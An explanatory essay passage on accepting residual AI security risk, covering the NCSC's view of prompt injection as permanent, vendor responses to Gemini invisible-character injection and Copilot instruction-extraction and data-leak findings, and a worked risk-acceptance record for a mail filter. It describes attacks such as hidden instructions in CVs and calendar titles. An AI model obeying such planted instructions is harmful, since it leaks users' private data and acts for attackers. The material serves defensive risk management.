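**The signatory knows the consequence.** For the mail provider, that means knowing the average loss per missed file and the worst plausible incident. If nobody can say what an attacker could do after the model makes a wrong decision, the risk is too undefined to accept.

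**Compensating controls are already working.** An isolated environment that the provider plans to build next quarter protects nobody this quarter.

**Monitoring can show that an assumption has failed.** The provider's ordinary statistics would barely change if either the number of altered files or the share that gets through doubled, so the provider needs another measurement, such as the detector's sample of the mail.

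**The signatory has the authority to accept a loss of this size.** The expected loss of €910,000 a year is within the head of engineering's limit, but at the top of the retest's margin of error it is slightly over €1 million, so the chief operating officer should sign.

An acceptance based on today's test should expire in less than a year, because malware models start missing many more attacks after a few months, according to the AI Village.

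If a condition isn't met, the owner can often reduce the risk it has to accept, for example by limiting an assistant to saving drafts. That assistant needs a much less demanding record than one that can send emails. If such limits aren't possible, the owner has to fix the weakness or not run the system.

### Prompt injection as a permanent risk

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has advised organisations to plan on the risk of prompt injection remaining. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, compares it with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Databases handle commands and data differently, so programmers can use a form of query in which the user's text can never become a command.

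Language models have no such separation, because they only predict the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. In his December 2025 post, he reasons from how the models work and gives no new measurements, but the adaptive tests on Gemini are consistent with his argument, and OpenAI expects much the same.

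David C wants security teams and risk owners to know that the risk will remain and that no product will remove it. To estimate the consequence, he suggests assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. An owner who couldn't tolerate that should take tools away. He also recommends that a model reading someone's text have no more privileges than that person. An assistant that reads emails from strangers would then have no tools that a stranger shouldn't control. If the system still can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

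His example is a recruiting system that scores CVs, in which a candidate hides an instruction to approve the application. If a recruiter reads every CV, the harm is small and the company could reasonably accept the risk. But if the system rejects people automatically, another candidate can lose an interview because of the trick. Employment is also one of the AI Act's high-risk fields, so from December 2027 the provider will have to meet the Act's requirements.

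For monitoring, he suggests logging what the model reads, writes and does. Attackers usually have to refine an injection, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal the attack before it succeeds. This won't catch an attacker who practises on their own account with the same product, because those failures appear in a different customer's log.

### Vendors that declined to call it a vulnerability

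Viktor Markopoulos of the security firm FireTail reported that Gemini read and followed text made of characters invisible on screen. An attacker could hide such text in an email or a calendar invitation. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google replied that this wasn't a security bug, that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (deceiving a person), and that a fix wouldn't make its users less exposed. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that this leaves the responsibility with the user.

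Markopoulos sees a greater danger because Gemini acts as a trusted assistant with access to mail and calendars. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, published under the name vict0ni, he describes a calendar event whose title looks like "Meeting" to the user but also contains hidden text that Gemini reads.

Users can't guard against text they can't see, so their caution is a poor compensating control, even though Google is right that attackers would still have other ways to deceive people after a fix. The calendar attack in Google DeepMind's own tests also leaked private data, which goes beyond deceiving the user. BGR reports that DeepSeek and Grok had the same weakness but ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the technique, so some defence was evidently feasible.

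Microsoft's bug bounty terms for AI products list issues that typically earn no reward, including prompt injections with no security impact on anyone except the attacker and kinds of vulnerability for which the company is already investigating broad mitigations. In one case, described second-hand by the security company TecnetOne, the engineer John Russell reported four problems in Microsoft's assistant Copilot, including injections that exposed its hidden instructions, and argued that they allowed risky behaviour. Microsoft replied that they didn't meet its criteria for a vulnerability.

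Microsoft treated another Copilot finding differently, repairing it on its own servers under the identifier CVE-2026-24301. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes a chain of flaws, found by the security firm Varonis, that let malicious links make Copilot leak sensitive data.

The difference makes sense if the test is whether someone other than the attacker gets hurt. A user who extracts Copilot's hidden instructions mainly affects Microsoft, which is entitled to accept that risk. A company that puts confidential information in its own assistant's instructions is in a different position, because it would bear the loss if a user extracted them.

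A bounty rule only determines what a company pays for, and Google's reply gave a reason but no end date or sign of monitoring. Both companies may have proper internal records that outsiders can't see. A business that uses Gemini or Copilot still needs its own record, because the vendor's decision doesn't account for what the assistant can access in that business.

### A record for the mail provider

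Suppose the retrained filter is ready, and 25% of altered files get past it in the adaptive test. The provider switches the detector off for all but a random 5% of the mail and signs the following record. The figures and dates are invented, and a real record would give people's names as well as their jobs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | The filter gives too much weight to ordinary text and formatting, which anyone can add to a malicious file. |
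| System | Retrained mail filter, released to all customers on 16 November 2026. |
| Original finding | 600 of 1,000 altered files passed the old filter on the first try. |
| Retest | 250 of 1,000 new files passed (probable range 22% to 28%). The testers knew how the new filter worked, and the detector was off. |
| Expected loss | 12.5 missed files and €2,500 a day, or about €220,000 by the expiry date. This assumes 50 altered files a day and €200 per missed file. |
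| Worst plausible incident | A break-in at a large customer after one employee opens a file, costing us about €3 million. |
| Harm to others | The €200 leaves out customers' own losses. Customer support will estimate these by 15 January 2027. |
| Fixes in place | Retrained filter, and a rule that blocks the reported text. |
| Options rejected | Running the detector on all mail would save €1,750 a day and cost €2,000. Removing scripts from all attachments would prevent €2,250 of losses a day, but our two-week trial put the cost of broken forms at €6,000. |
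| Compensating controls | The mail program opens documents from new senders with scripts switched off until the recipient allows them. The mail program team maintains this, and the €200 depends on it. Security staff can hold any file type within an hour. |
| Monitoring | The detector checks a random 5% of the mail. The red team attacks the filter again in January. |
| Triggers for review | The sample contains 20 or more confirmed attacks in a four-week period; one incident costs over €500,000; someone publishes the method; or the mail program team changes its control. |
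| Response to a trigger | Security switches the detector on for all mail within a day. The chief operating officer reviews this acceptance within three days. |
| Dissent | The head of security would still remove scripts, because we don't know what customers lose. |
| Risk owner | Owner of the mail filter. |
| Accepted by | Chief operating officer, 16 November 2026. |
| Expires | 12 February 2027. If nobody renews it, security switches the detector on for all mail. |
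| Accepted earlier | About €170,000 in losses and review costs while we waited for this filter. |

If the assumptions hold, the detector should find about 12 altered files in the sample every four weeks. The trigger is 20, and chance alone would produce 20 or more in about 2.6% of those periods, or once every three years. If attackers got back to their old pass rate of 60%, the sample would contain about 29 altered files, and the count would have a 97% chance of reaching the trigger within four weeks.

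Running the detector on all mail would already be worthwhile at a rate that produces about 14 finds. But a trigger of 14 would cause a false alarm in roughly a third of periods, and people would soon stop taking it seriously.

The sample wouldn't include an attack that fools both the filter and the detector, which is part of the reason for the January test.

### When renewal becomes a habit

An expiry date achieves little if renewing the record takes only a signature. If the provider keeps renewing this one for two years, it will accept losses of about €1.8 million, although each signature covers only three months and at most about €220,000. Each renewal can look reasonable because the three-month loss is always small compared with the cost of another project.

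Keeping a running total in the record helps, because whoever signs the fourth renewal can see the whole sum. The provider can also require new evidence from a fresh attack before each renewal. Two testers working for ten days at €100 an hour each would cost €16,000, which adds about 7% to the accepted loss. That seems a fair price for knowing whether the 25% still holds.

The default that applies when nobody signs may matter most. In this record, the detector comes back on for all mail, which costs the provider only about €250 a day more than it saves, a loss managers can easily accept. If the only safe default is to shut down a popular product, managers will be under great pressure to sign regardless of the evidence.

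Repeated renewal isn't always a sign of neglect, however. If David C is right about prompt injection, owners of language-model agents will have to renew the same acceptance for as long as they run the agents. At each renewal, they should check whether the agent has gained new tools or access to new data, because either can make a successful attack much more harmful even if the attack success rate stays the same.

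### Accepting a risk that others bear

The mail provider counted only its own losses from missed files. Suppose customer support reports in January that each missed file also costs customers €800 on average. The total loss is then €12,500 a day instead of €2,500, and removing scripts would prevent about €11,250 of it at a cost of €6,000 in broken forms. Removing scripts, which the provider had rejected, would then be clearly worthwhile, even though neither the filter nor the attackers had changed.

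The rules differ in whose risks the signatory must consider. SP 800-37 requires the signatory to consider the risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as to the agency. The US bank guidance defines model risk in terms of financial consequences, and most of its examples, such as errors in financial statements, are problems for the bank itself. A bank could follow this guidance closely and still give little weight to a customer who loses their savings to fraud.

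One partial answer is to let the people at risk choose. The provider could tell customers, without revealing the method, that some malicious documents with scripts still get through, and offer a setting that removes scripts from their mail. A law firm that never receives forms with scripts could switch it on without losing anything it needs. But many customers will ignore the notice, and small businesses may not understand it.

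This also doesn't help people who aren't customers. An attacker who takes over one customer's computer may use it to defraud someone who has never heard of the provider, and the victims of a weapon built with a jailbroken model would have had no setting to change. When a model could cause this kind of harm, an outside body should share the decision to accept the risk.
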